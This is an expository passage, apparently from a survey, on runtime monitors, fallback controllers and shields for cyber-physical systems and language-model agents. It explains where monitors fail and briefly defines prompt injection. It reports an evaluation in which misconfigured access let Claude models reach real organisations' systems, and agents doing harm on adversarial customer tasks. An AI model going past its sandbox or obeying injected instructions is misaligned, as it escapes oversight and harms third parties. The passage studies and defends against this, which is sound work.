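The main theorem establishes that the current state is safe if the model is provably safe, the run started in a state that meets the model's initial condition, and every pair of successive states so far satisfies the monitor's formula. The theorem holds because each successful check shows that the model has a run from one state to the next, and these runs combine into a single run from the initial state to the current one. The safety proof covers every run of the model, including this one.

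The theorem applies only when the system takes readings, not between them. It doesn't guarantee that the next state will be safe, because the tank could start to behave differently a second later. It also refers to the true level, which the monitor can measure only through a sensor.

With an actual sensor, the equation `x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺` would almost never hold exactly, so the monitor would raise constant false alarms. The designer therefore adds the expected errors to the model and proves it safe again. If the measured level `xs` may differ from the true one by up to `u`, the flow can flow up to `d` times as fast as the controller intended, and the clock may run slow by a fraction `c`, Mitsch and Platzer's upper limit becomes

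`f ≤ (m − xs − u)(1 − c) / (d·ε)`

When the sensor reads 9 litres with an error of up to 0.2 litres, the limit falls from 0.5 to 0.4 litres per second. If the flow may also be 10% too strong and the clock 5% too slow, the limit falls to about 0.35. Larger tolerances reduce false alarms, but the tank fills more slowly and the monitor may miss a small leak.

The guarantee no longer holds if the sensor's error is larger than the designer assumed. Suppose the sensor always reads 1 litre too low, while the designer allowed for 0.2 litres. When the true level is 9, the sensor shows 8, and the controller may choose a flow of (10 − 8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.9. Two seconds later the sensor shows 9.8, as the model predicts, but the true level would be 10.8, so the tank has overflowed. Comparing successive readings cannot reveal an error that is the same in all of them. To detect it, the designer would need a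 second sensor or some other independent measurement.

### Fallback controllers

When a check fails, a fallback controller takes over. Engineers had already used this arrangement, called Simplex, in which a simple trusted controller stands by to replace a more complex one. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) says that ModelPlex differs from Simplex mainly in deriving its monitors from the verified model, with a proof that they are correct, and in checking the physical behaviour as well as the controller's decisions.

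Whether the fallback can help depends on what went wrong. A bad decision does no harm until it reaches the valves, so ModelPlex derives a separate controller monitor that checks each decision before the system carries it out. If the controller asks for a flow of 0.8 when the limit is 0.5, the fallback can choose a permitted flow instead. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) prove in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that such a replacement keeps the system safe if the physical system then behaves as the model predicts.

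A physical deviation is harder to deal with, because the monitor detects it only through its effects. Suppose the level is 9 litres, the controller chooses a permitted flow of 0.5 litres per second, and a broken pipe adds another 0.3. The monitor can first detect the deviation at the next reading, 2 seconds later, but by then 1.6 litres have come in and the tank has overflowed.

Mitsch and Platzer's theorem for this case guarantees recovery only if the fallback acts at the start of the deviation and the physical system follows the model from then on. They contrast this with ordinary software, where stopping a program when it violates a rule may be enough. A car that is about to hit another car cannot undo its earlier actions. A rule such as "keep at least one foot away from other cars" therefore has to become a rule about stopping distance, which depends on speed, so that the rule applies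 well before a collision is inevitable.

To act early enough, a monitor needs a limit on how far reality may deviate from the model. ModelPlex's prediction monitor uses this limit to check whether a decision would be safe even in the worst case. If up to 0.3 litres per second of extra water may come in, a flow `f` is acceptable only if

`9 + 2(f + 0.3) ≤ 10`

so the highest acceptable flow is 0.2. The monitor rejects 0.5 before the valve opens, and the level cannot exceed 10 before the next reading. But if the pipe adds 0.6 litres per second, the tank can still overflow. Mitsch and Platzer show that some limit of this kind is unavoidable, because no controller can guarantee safety if the system may deviate arbitrarily between readings. Without a limit, their method can only start the fallback at the earliest opportunity and hope that this is soon enough.

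The fallback must also be strong enough. The tank can drain at most 1 litre per second, so if a burst pipe adds 2 per second, the level keeps rising even when the fallback starts immediately.

Programmers can also introduce errors when they turn a verified formula into software. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) address this in *VeriPhy* with a tool that generates executable controllers and monitors, along with a proof that both match the model. They tested these on commercially available robot hardware. The main remaining assumption is that the model describes the physical environment correctly, and the monitors check this during the run.

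### Verifying again with learned probabilities

A single event can disprove an assumption such as "the driver never presses both pedals", but not an assumption about probability. If a step in a robot's repair job is assumed to fail with probability 0.01, an occasional failure is expected. The monitor therefore has to collect observations, estimate the probability from them and repeat the verification with the new estimate.

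This method is called runtime probabilistic model checking. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) credits Radu Calinescu and colleagues with using it in 2011 to keep web-based services reliable, and Simos Gerasimou, Calinescu and Alec Banks with first applying it to underwater vehicles in 2014. An earlier method used confidence intervals to learn the parameters from observed data alone. The 2018 paper uses Bayesian updating instead, so engineers can also include what they knew before the mission.

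Suppose a robot has to carry out three independent repair steps, and the chance that at least one fails must not exceed 5%. Before the mission, its designer believes that each step fails with probability 0.01. The plan meets the requirement, because

`1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.030`

or 3.0%. The designer represents this belief as a Beta(1, 99) distribution, which assigns a weight to every possible failure probability and has a mean of 1/100. Updating it is easy, because failures add to the first number and successes to the second. If the robot then observes 3 failures in 50 trials of the same kind of step, the distribution becomes Beta(4, 146), with a mean of 4/150 ≈ 0.027. The new chance of failure is

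`1 − (146/150)³ ≈ 0.078`

or 7.8%, so the plan no longer meets the requirement. Leaving out one of the steps wouldn't be enough, because two steps still have a 5.3% chance of failure. With a single step the chance is 2.7%, so the robot could do the most urgent repair and then return.

The conclusion depends on how much weight the designer gives to earlier experience. A Beta(1, 99) prior counts as much as 100 earlier trials. A Beta(10, 990) prior has the same mean but counts as much as 1,000.

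| Starting point | Estimated failure probability per step after 3 failures in 50 trials | Chance of failure over three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency only | 6.0% | 16.9% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 2.7% | 7.8% |
| Beta(10, 990) | 1.2% | 3.7% |

A robot that started with Beta(10, 990) would continue with the plan. That is reasonable if the earlier experience comes from similar conditions, but dangerous if it comes from a calm test pool and the robot is now in a strong current. Old observations from the mission itself can have the same effect. If the robot had started with Beta(1, 99) and first completed 900 trials without a failure, the same 3 failures in 50 would raise its estimated chance of failure to only about 0.4%, even if conditions had just become much worse. The designer can give older observations less weight, but the estimate then rests on less evidence.

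*Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) uses ranges instead of single estimates. Its method learns how often ordinary events occur, and also covers events a robot may never have observed, such as a catastrophic failure. It then calculates ranges for results such as the mission's duration and probability of success. In the example above, a failure probability between 1% and 3% per step would give a 3.0% to 8.7% chance of failure for the whole job. The 5% limit lies inside this range, so the verifier cannot determine whether the plan meets it. A cautious designer would have the robot stop, while another might let it collect more data first. Zhao and colleagues applied the method to an underwater robot that inspects and repairs infrastructure.

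Verifying again with new numbers corrects the model's parameters but not its structure. The calculation for the repair job treats the three steps as independent. If one damaged gripper would make all three fail, that assumption is wrong, and a better estimate for each step does not correct it.

### Assumptions without a monitor

A monitor can check an assumption only if someone has identified it and connected it to a signal. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes evaluations in which Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had left access open, and the models reached the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the evaluation logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

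*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes that designers specify five things for every assumption they monitor: the assumption itself, the signal and how often it arrives, the threshold at which the assumption counts as false, the response and its deadline, and who is responsible for resolving the problem. The monitor protects the water tank only if the response meets its deadline. If the tank can overflow 2 seconds after a pipe breaks, a technician responding to an alarm would be too late to prevent it.

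The paper also recommends watching for gradual changes. A robot that has to replan more and more often, or takes longer over each task, may be nearing the limits of its model even if it hasn't violated any of them. The monitor can also fail, for example because its data are out of date or it raises so many alarms that operators ignore them. Essential protection on the robot should therefore keep working if the connection to a central monitor breaks.

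No monitor can check certain assumptions, such as the fairness assumption that a robot will eventually get through a door if it keeps trying. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists the assumptions behind a proof among the things monitors should check, but notes that a system may have verified properties that no monitor can check directly.

Research on combining these methods over a system's whole life is at an early stage. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose a framework that links proofs from the design phase to checks during operation and to later changes in the system. They have carried out the design phase for a robot that inspects nuclear facilities, using one tool to verify its functions and another to calculate risks. They have not yet carried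 out the phases in which a monitor would test those proofs against the real environment.

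## How can a monitor judge danger when it sees only part of the state?

The monitor for the water tank needs readings of the water level. For many hazards, no such reading exists or the monitor doesn't receive it. A monitor may have less information than the agent, for example if it receives a booking program's actions but not the airline's replies. It may also have different information, for example if its ceiling camera shows a person standing behind a robot. In both cases, it has to estimate the state from its own observations.

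### From alarms to a risk

Suppose a plane is about to land, and a maintenance vehicle is on the runway with probability 0.1. Every second, a detector takes a reading and sounds an alarm with probability 0.9 if the vehicle is on the runway and 0.2 if it isn't. The monitor revises its belief state by Bayesian updating, as the coffee robot does.

| Readings so far | On the runway | Not on the runway | Probability that the vehicle is on the runway |
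|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Alarm | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Alarm, alarm | 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.036 | 0.69 |
| Alarm, alarm, silence | 0.081 × 0.1 = 0.0081 | 0.036 × 0.8 = 0.0288 | 0.22 |

If the plane must abort the landing when this probability exceeds 0.5, it aborts at the second alarm. The first two readings are both alarms in 81% of cases if the vehicle is there and in 4% if it isn't. With a limit of 0.3, one alarm would be enough, so the first reading would detect 90% of the vehicles but also stop 20% of the safe landings. These figures assume that the vehicle doesn't move and that the detector's errors are independent.

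The danger also depends on what could happen next. Suppose the chance of a collision is 0.6 if the vehicle is on the runway and 0.05 if it is beside the runway, since it could still drive onto it. After two alarms, the probability that the vehicle is on the runway is 0.69, so the chance of a collision is 0.69 × 0.6 + 0.31 × 0.05 ≈ 0.43.

### When nobody knows how likely a choice is

Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, study a harder version of the landing problem, in which the vehicle can move and nobody knows how likely its driver is to cross. They model the plane, the vehicle and the detector as a Markov decision process, where some steps have fixed probabilities and others are choices with no assigned probability. The monitor has to find the highest risk that these choices could produce, given the readings so far.

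The usual method, called filtering, updates the belief state after every reading. The monitor tracks a set of possible states if the model contains only open choices, a single distribution if it contains only probabilities, and a set of distributions if it contains both. For example, after the first alarm, the vehicle is on the runway with probability 1/3. A driver beside the runway may then wait, which leaves the probability at 1/3, or drive onto it, which raises the probability to 1. A driver who tossed a coin would produce a value in between, but the monitor can ignore such values because the risk is always highest at one of the extremes.

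Even the extreme distributions can be too many to track. Suppose the vehicle is equally likely to be at any of n crossings, and at each one the driver may either stay back or move up to the edge. If the detector can't distinguish these positions, each of the 2ⁿ ways to make the choices leads to a different extreme distribution. Junges and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that a model with only 2n + 1 states can require 2ⁿ distributions, which is more than a million for 41 states.

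The monitor can't keep only the distribution that looks most dangerous now, because later readings may make another one more dangerous. It also can't safely round small probabilities down to 0. If the next reading is possible only in a state whose probability was rounded to 0, the monitor will calculate that the reading was impossible, and its risk estimate may be wrong by any amount.

Junges and colleagues therefore offer two algorithms. The first is filtering with a geometric test that removes every distribution lying between others. The second, called unrolling, turns the whole trace into a model-checking problem:

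1. Make one copy of the model for each reading, so that a run moves from copy to copy.
2. If a run is in a state that doesn't match the reading at that step, send it back to the start.
3. After the last reading, send the run to "harm" with a probability equal to the risk of its current state, and otherwise to "no harm".
4. Calculate the highest probability of reaching "harm" over all ways of making the open choices.

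Restarting has the same effect as dividing by the total in the updating rule. In the first example, a run produces two alarms and ends on the runway with probability 0.081, produces two alarms and ends off it with probability 0.036, and otherwise starts again. After any restarts, it therefore ends on the runway with probability 0.081/0.117 ≈ 0.69, as in the table. The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the model and the length of the trace, but the memory needed grows with every reading, whereas filtering can discard old readings.

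The researchers tested both algorithms on 50 random traces per task, using one core of a laptop. They stopped a trace if a single update took more than a second. The table shows how many of the 50 traces each method kept up with for 500 readings. Unrolling appears twice because they tried it with an exact solver and with an iterative one.

| Task | States in the model | Filtering | Unrolling, exact solver | Unrolling, iterative solver |
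|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, simple detector | 20,910 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Landing, detector whose accuracy changes | 41,820 | 0 | 11 | 50 |
| Robot that must not run out of power | 90,145 | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| Avoiding a robot with a hidden direction | 377,101 | 50 | 45 | 43 |
| Avoiding a robot that is often out of view | 2,161 | 1 | 49 | 35 |

On the traces where the method kept up, an update after 100 or 500 readings took at most 0.14 seconds on average for both filtering and the exact solver. Apart from the second landing task, the smallest model was the hardest for filtering, which handled the largest without trouble. The difficulty depends less on the total number of states than on how many still fit the readings and how much the open choices affect their probabilities.

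### When the model comes from data

Both algorithms need a model with correct probabilities. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) use simulated runs, before the system goes into use, to learn a range for each probability that narrows with more data. The monitor then reports the highest risk that any values within these ranges allow. If the true values lie within the ranges, the monitor never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor with the same observations would.

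In one task, where a robot has to avoid another, a monitor that used single estimates instead of ranges underestimated the risk of almost half of the traces, though usually by a little. The monitor that used ranges almost always erred on the side of caution. The difference was larger in a model with regions that runs rarely reach. The single estimates there rested on very few observations, and the monitor that used them classified some highly dangerous traces as harmless. The monitor that used ranges needed more computing time, taking 20 milliseconds per trace instead of 1.8 in one test.

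The designer still has to know which states and transitions exist. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some state variables from the learner, the monitor with ranges also underestimated the risk on one task. Even with all the variables, the ranges are guaranteed to converge to the true values only as the number of samples grows without limit, so a range may miss the true value after any finite number of samples.

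### Shields

A monitor that reports a risk does not determine the response. A shield is a kind of supervisor that blocks every action after which safety can no longer be guaranteed. Researchers often use shields in reinforcement learning, where an agent improves its policy by trial and error. A proof about the shield covers every policy that chooses only allowed actions, so it stays valid while training changes the policy.

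*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes how to compute shields for agents that can't observe the full state. The shield tracks which states are still possible, but not how probable each one is. Suppose a robot is at position 1 or 2 in a corridor with a stairwell at position 3. The shield blocks a step forward whether the probability of being at position 2 is 50% or 1%, because either way the robot might fall. It allows the robot to read a sign that shows its position. If the sign shows 1, position 2 is no longer possible, and the shield allows the step.

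Computing such a shield requires finding a collection of safe sets. No set in the collection may contain a forbidden state, and each set must have an action that leads to another set in the collection, whatever the agent observes next. The shield then allows exactly the actions that stay within the collection. Carr and colleagues also require that the agent can still reach its goal from every set, since otherwise it might avoid harm but get stuck. They find these sets with a solver for logical constraints, which took at most a few minutes in their experiments.

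The designer needs to know what the agent can observe in each state and which transitions are possible, but not the transition probabilities or rewards. For the requirement to reach the goal, the list of transitions has to be exact, because an extra transition might lead the shield to rely on a route that doesn't exist. If the only requirement is to avoid forbidden states, the list may contain extra transitions, which merely make the shield more cautious. A missing transition can make the shield unsafe in either case.

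The shield can't force the agent to reach its goal. The agent is certain to reach it only if it keeps trying every allowed action, for instance by picking each one with some positive probability.

Carr and colleagues tested shields in six small grid worlds, two of which have 270 and 331 states. The table gives results for one learning algorithm, averaged over the six worlds. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, each with at most one violation. In the last two rows, the researchers removed the shield after 1,000 episodes.

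| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Without a shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| With a shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The shielded agents never violated the requirement, as the theorem guarantees. They often learned faster too, because they didn't waste episodes on crashes. In a maze with hidden traps, an agent choosing random actions crashed after about 12 steps without a shield and reached the exit after about 47 steps with one. An agent that received the set of possible states but had no shield learned somewhat faster but still made unsafe choices.

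Shields didn't always help the agent learn. In a world where the agent must get past a faster robot, random actions reached the goal in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one, so successes remained rare. The shield mainly blocked actions that seldom cause a collision, and it barely improved the agent's performance.

### Predicting what a language-model agent will do

Nobody has a list of every state and transition of a language-model agent, so *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns a small model from records of the agent's past runs. ProbGuard is meant to predict violations early enough to prevent them, whereas a rule-based monitor may react only when a violation is imminent.

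In one ProbGuard example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An expert chooses a few true-or-false statements, such as "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the time limit has passed". Each combination of true and false values is a state. ProbGuard counts how often the agent moved from each state to each other state in past runs, and uses the counts to build a Markov chain, a model in which fixed probabilities determine the next state. To avoid treating rare events as impossible, it adds 1 to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible. If a state has three possible successors and one of them never occurred in 10 visits, the estimated probability of moving to that successor is 1/13, or about 8%.

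During a run, ProbGuard calculates the probability that, from its current state, the agent will stay safe, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold. Suppose the stove is on and the agent is away. At each step it returns with probability 0.3, stays away with probability 0.6 and exceeds the time limit with probability 0.1. The probability that it exceeds the limit before returning is therefore 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. If we ignore later absences, the probability of staying safe is 0.75, so ProbGuard would intervene at a threshold of 0.9 but not at 0.7. It can halt the agent, or add a warning to the agent's prompt and let the agent choose what to do.

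The statistical guarantee is "probably approximately correct", meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model's estimate of the chance of staying safe is within ε of the true value. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this requires between 185 and 1,016 past runs for the driving tasks, which use plain frequencies, and between 530 and about 100,000 for the household tasks, which use the added counts. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per task, so the guarantee does not cover the models they tested.

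The household agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halt below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halt below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Halting at the strictest threshold prevented almost all unsafe runs, but it also prevented most of the useful work. Warning the agent prevented more unsafe runs and allowed more useful work than halting at a threshold of 0.5, but one run in seven was still unsafe.

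The researchers also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. With a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned before every violation. The warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, and the shortest was less than the roughly 0.1 seconds ProbGuard needs for one calculation. With a threshold of 0.7, one collision warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but ProbGuard raised an alarm on every safe drive, so a driver would soon learn to ignore it.

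A more basic objection is that future runs may differ from past ones. Wang and colleagues collect all runs before deployment and don't update the model afterwards. Their guarantee limits the error from having too few runs, but not from having runs of the wrong kind. If the developer replaces the language model or the agent moves to a home where the front door is further from the kitchen, the old frequencies may no longer apply. The frequencies also come from runs without warnings, and a warning can change what the agent does next.

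The states may also leave out something important. In the stove example, an agent that has been away for one minute is in the same state as one that has been away for nine, so ProbGuard assigns them the same risk. An agent that has just learned of a second errand will probably stay away longer, but none of the three statements records the errand. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover such errors. More runs would not correct them, so the expert has to add the missing statement.

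### Shields that change during the run

When conditions change, a system can keep learning the model while the agent acts. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method by Pranger and colleagues that updates the transition probabilities from observed behaviour and computes a new shield at regular intervals. Masaki Waga and colleagues also learn the model's structure but assume a deterministic environment, while Tappler and colleagues allow it to behave randomly.

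*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The method learns a range for each probability and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. By default, the shield allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for 100 steps with probability at least 0.95. If no action meets this condition, the shield allows those that are almost as safe as the safest one.

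Early in training the ranges are wide, and the designer must decide how the shield treats them. Suppose an action leads to harm with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A pessimistic shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. But if the pessimistic shield always blocks it, the agent never collects the data that might show the action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent choose a random action 5% of the time, including actions the shield would block, so the shield can't guarantee safety during learning.

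In one task, the agent earns rewards for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well. The final policy crashed in 99.2% of runs without a shield and in 4.5% with a shield computed from the true probabilities. With the learned shield, it crashed in about 4% of runs but earned less than half as much reward as with the shield computed from the true probabilities.

Caution didn't always make the agents safer. In an aircraft task, the pessimistic shield kept the agent on a mediocre route because there was more data about that route than about safer alternatives. Updating the shield more often could also make agents less safe. In a task where the agent had to get around a predator, recomputing the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 raised the share of unsafe runs from 4.5% to 9.7%.

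The shield also has to look far enough ahead. In another task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a hidden long-term risk. A shield that looked up to 75 steps ahead allowed the risky road, which led to harm in 40.1% of runs. One that looked 100 steps ahead blocked it, and no run ended in harm.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) covers environments whose hidden properties vary from run to run. The shield infers these properties as the agent acts and adds a margin for prediction errors before selecting which actions to block. This reduced violations in simulations, including under conditions absent from training. The method needs data from earlier runs, and its safety guarantees depend on assumptions about how the designer measures harm.

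*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) points out that a shield can provide provable safety if there are formal guarantees on the accuracy of a learned model. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) takes this approach with models of physical systems, like those used for the water tank. The designer leaves some quantities in the model unknown, such as how strongly a train responds to its controls, and writes the shield's rules in terms of bounds on these quantities. The shield becomes less restrictive as measurements tighten the bounds.

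Suppose a train is travelling at 20 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by at least 0.5 metres per second every second. It may need up to 20²/(2 × 0.5) = 400 metres to stop, so the shield has to start braking that far before the stopping point. If measurements show that the brakes slow the train by at least 0.8 metres per second every second, the shield can wait until 250 metres before that point. Both distances are safe if the bounds on braking are correct. But if it starts to rain and the brakes weaken to 0.6, the train needs 333 metres, and a shield that still relies on measurements from the dry track will brake too late.

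## How well does runtime monitoring work on language-model agents?

Nobody can model a language-model agent the way an engineer can model a train from measurements of its brakes. Developers can describe what the agent's tools do, but its program is a neural network, so a verifier has no readable instructions from which to derive the agent's next steps. The agent also has no proper knowledge base. Everything it has learned during the run is text in its input, and no logic determines what the model will conclude from that text. The model may overlook a sentence or act on something the text doesn't support. Designers therefore have no action theory on which to base an advance proof or a supervisor's lookahead.

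They can still observe the agent's tool calls. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe the execution of such an agent as a loop:

1. The language model reads its input and writes some text.
2. If the text contains a tool call, the surrounding software extracts the tool's name and arguments. If it doesn't, the text goes to the user and the loop ends.
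3. The software runs the tool.
4. The software adds the tool's result to the model's input, and the loop starts again.

The agent learns in the fourth step. In the travel example, the airline could answer only yes or no, but a tool result can be a whole email or web page. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in such text, hoping the agent will follow it as if it came from the user.

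A monitor can check each call between the second and third steps. As Xiao and colleagues point out, the model's reasoning affects the outside world only through the calls it makes, so the monitor doesn't have to understand the reasoning. But the software must hold the call back until the monitor has decided. Ferrando distinguishes such decision points from observations, like a progress report from another company's agent, which arrive too late to prevent anything. The designer also has to choose whether the system lets the call through (fail-open) or blocks it (fail-closed) if the monitor crashes or takes too long.

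### Three ways to check a tool call

AgentSpec, by Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun, uses rules that each name a triggering event, a condition to test and a response. For example, a refund call might trigger a rule that tests whether the amount is above $100 and, if so, asks a person. Such rules are easy to write if the condition concerns only the current call. Kekatos and colleagues note that some AgentSpec rules also take earlier events into account.

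Agent-C, a system by Kamath and colleagues, has a language for rules about the sequence of tool calls, with operators such as "before" and "after". One rule, for a shop, lets the agent look up an order only if it has already successfully looked up the customer by email and the order belongs to that customer. The trace may not show who owns the order, so Agent-C can also query the shop's database through functions that the tool developers supply.

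Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into first-order logic, and a solver checks whether the trace, with the proposed call added, can still be continued in a way that satisfies the rules. Agent-C rejects the call unless the solver finds that it can. With an open-weight model, Agent-C then goes back to the start of the call and has the model write a different one. Commercial providers don't give access to all the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to prompt their models again from the beginning.

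Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C lets through keeps the trace compliant with the rules. The proof assumes that nobody else changes the tools' data during the run, which excludes exogenous events such as a colleague cancelling an order while the agent is processing it. The proof also doesn't guarantee that every run complies by the time it ends. If a rule requires the agent to close each file it opens, and the agent stops with a file still open, the run ends with an error status and may violate the rule.

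Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, uses contracts that each pair an assumption about the environment with a guarantee from the agent. Both are written in temporal logic for runs that end, and are built from simple tests, such as which tool the agent is calling, whether an argument matches a pattern, or how many calls the agent has made. Each assumption and guarantee corresponds to a finite automaton, so the checking uses no language model. When a contract fails, the system reports whether the agent or its environment was responsible.

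| | AgentSpec | Agent-C | ContrAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of a rule | Trigger, condition and response | Required order of calls, with conditions on their data | Assumption and guarantee |
| Time of the check | When the triggering event occurs | While the model is generating the call | After the model has proposed the call |
| Method | Rule interpreter | Logic solver | Automata |
| Response to a violation | Whatever the rule specifies | The model generates another call | Block, redirect or ask a person |

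ContrAgent checks its contracts for conflicts before the run, but then monitors each contract separately. It can therefore be late to report a conflict that arises during the run, such as the earlier one between an unrecorded refund and closed accounts.

### A refund policy in ContrAgent

Xiao and colleagues give the example of a shop that requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. The assumption is simply "true", so the guarantee always applies. In the notation used for the earlier refund rule, it is

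`(¬refund until approval) ∧ G(refund → amount ≤ 42)`

Suppose the agent proposes the following actions in one session:

| Proposed action | Verdict if the action went ahead | ContrAgent's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | Temporarily violated, because the approval is still missing | Allows it |
| 2. Refund $30 | Permanently violated, because the refund comes before the approval | Blocks it |
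| 3. Obtain approval | Temporarily satisfied | Allows it |
| 4. Refund $50 | Permanently violated, because the amount is too high | Blocks it |
| 5. Refund $40 | Temporarily satisfied | Allows it |
| 6. Refund another $40 | Temporarily satisfied | Allows it |

ContrAgent blocks only permanent violations, so it lets the agent look up the order. It also removes blocked calls from the trace, so the attempt in row 2 doesn't rule out later refunds. After each rejection, the model receives a message that names the contract and, where possible, the missing step. For row 2, that step would be getting approval.

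By row 6, the agent has paid $80, because the formula limits each refund but not their total. ContrAgent can keep counters, so the designer could add a limit on the total. The designer should also have used the weaker "until", because with the ordinary one, a session without an approval ends in violation even if the customer only asked about opening hours. A monitor cannot detect either mistake, because it enforces exactly what the designer has written.

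Some contracts require a follow-up action, such as a confirmation after every refund. When the agent is about to finish, ContrAgent reminds it of any missing follow-ups. If the agent ignores the reminder, the contract fails.

### Tests on running agents

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks in which another language model plays the customer. They added 17 adversarial tasks to each domain, in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids, such as a refund to a different payment method. They compared Agent-C with unprotected agents, AgentSpec, and DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call against the written policy. The table gives the retail results. Its second column of figures counts only tasks that the agent completed without breaking the policy.

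| Agent and protection | Followed the policy | Completed the task | Did harm in adversarial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 0% |
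| GPT-5, none | 91.9% | 71.0% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 0% |

Given the proof, we should expect perfect compliance as long as the rules in Agent-C's language match the policy used for scoring. The number of completed tasks is more informative because a monitor could easily have reduced it. It rose instead, partly because an agent that has to authenticate the customer first can often do so and then continue. The harm results of zero come from only 17 tasks in each setting.

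Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and AgentSpec's developers might have written better ones, so the comparison with AgentSpec needs some caution. AgentSpec also did slightly better than Agent-C in one case, completing 38.7% of the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, while Agent-C completed 35.8%. Agent-C increased that model's average time per task by about 44%, from 333 seconds without protection to 480 seconds.

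Writing rules in a formal language takes expertise, so Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy into such rules. With these rules, a smaller Qwen model followed the policy in every task and completed 42.1% of them, the same results as with the handwritten rules.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, which has customer-service tasks from seven areas, including banks, hotels and libraries. They ran 40 tasks per area with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The procedures allow the customer's request in some tasks and require the agent to refuse it in others.

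| Protection | Completed permitted tasks | Prevented forbidden tasks | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no procedures in the prompt | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The unprotected agent had never seen the procedures, so its 32% doesn't show that it disobeyed them. The agent that had them in its prompt is a better comparison. It refused many permitted requests, and its success rate fell from 87% on tasks with one or two constraints to 18% on those with ten or more. With a weaker model, the prompted agent prevented only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still prevented 98%, because ContrAgent's verdicts don't depend on the model.

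Xiao and colleagues derived these contracts directly from the benchmark's own procedures. The test therefore shows that ContrAgent can enforce clear rules, but not how well it would work with a vague company handbook. On recorded runs from 23 models, the same contracts caught about 75% of the unsafe runs, but only 55% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers attribute the misses to requirements that the contracts don't cover.

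Contracts can also reveal violations in runs that appear successful. On τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the area. If all four attempts must also be free of contract violations, the figure falls to 0% in every area. However, nearly all of this drop comes from a single rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, a lapse that a simple count of violations weighs the same as a fraudulent refund. Without that rule, the figures are between 19% and 59%.

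All these results come from the researchers who built the systems. Two of the three people behind ContrAgent are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software was the starting point for the implementation.

### Labels on what the agent has read

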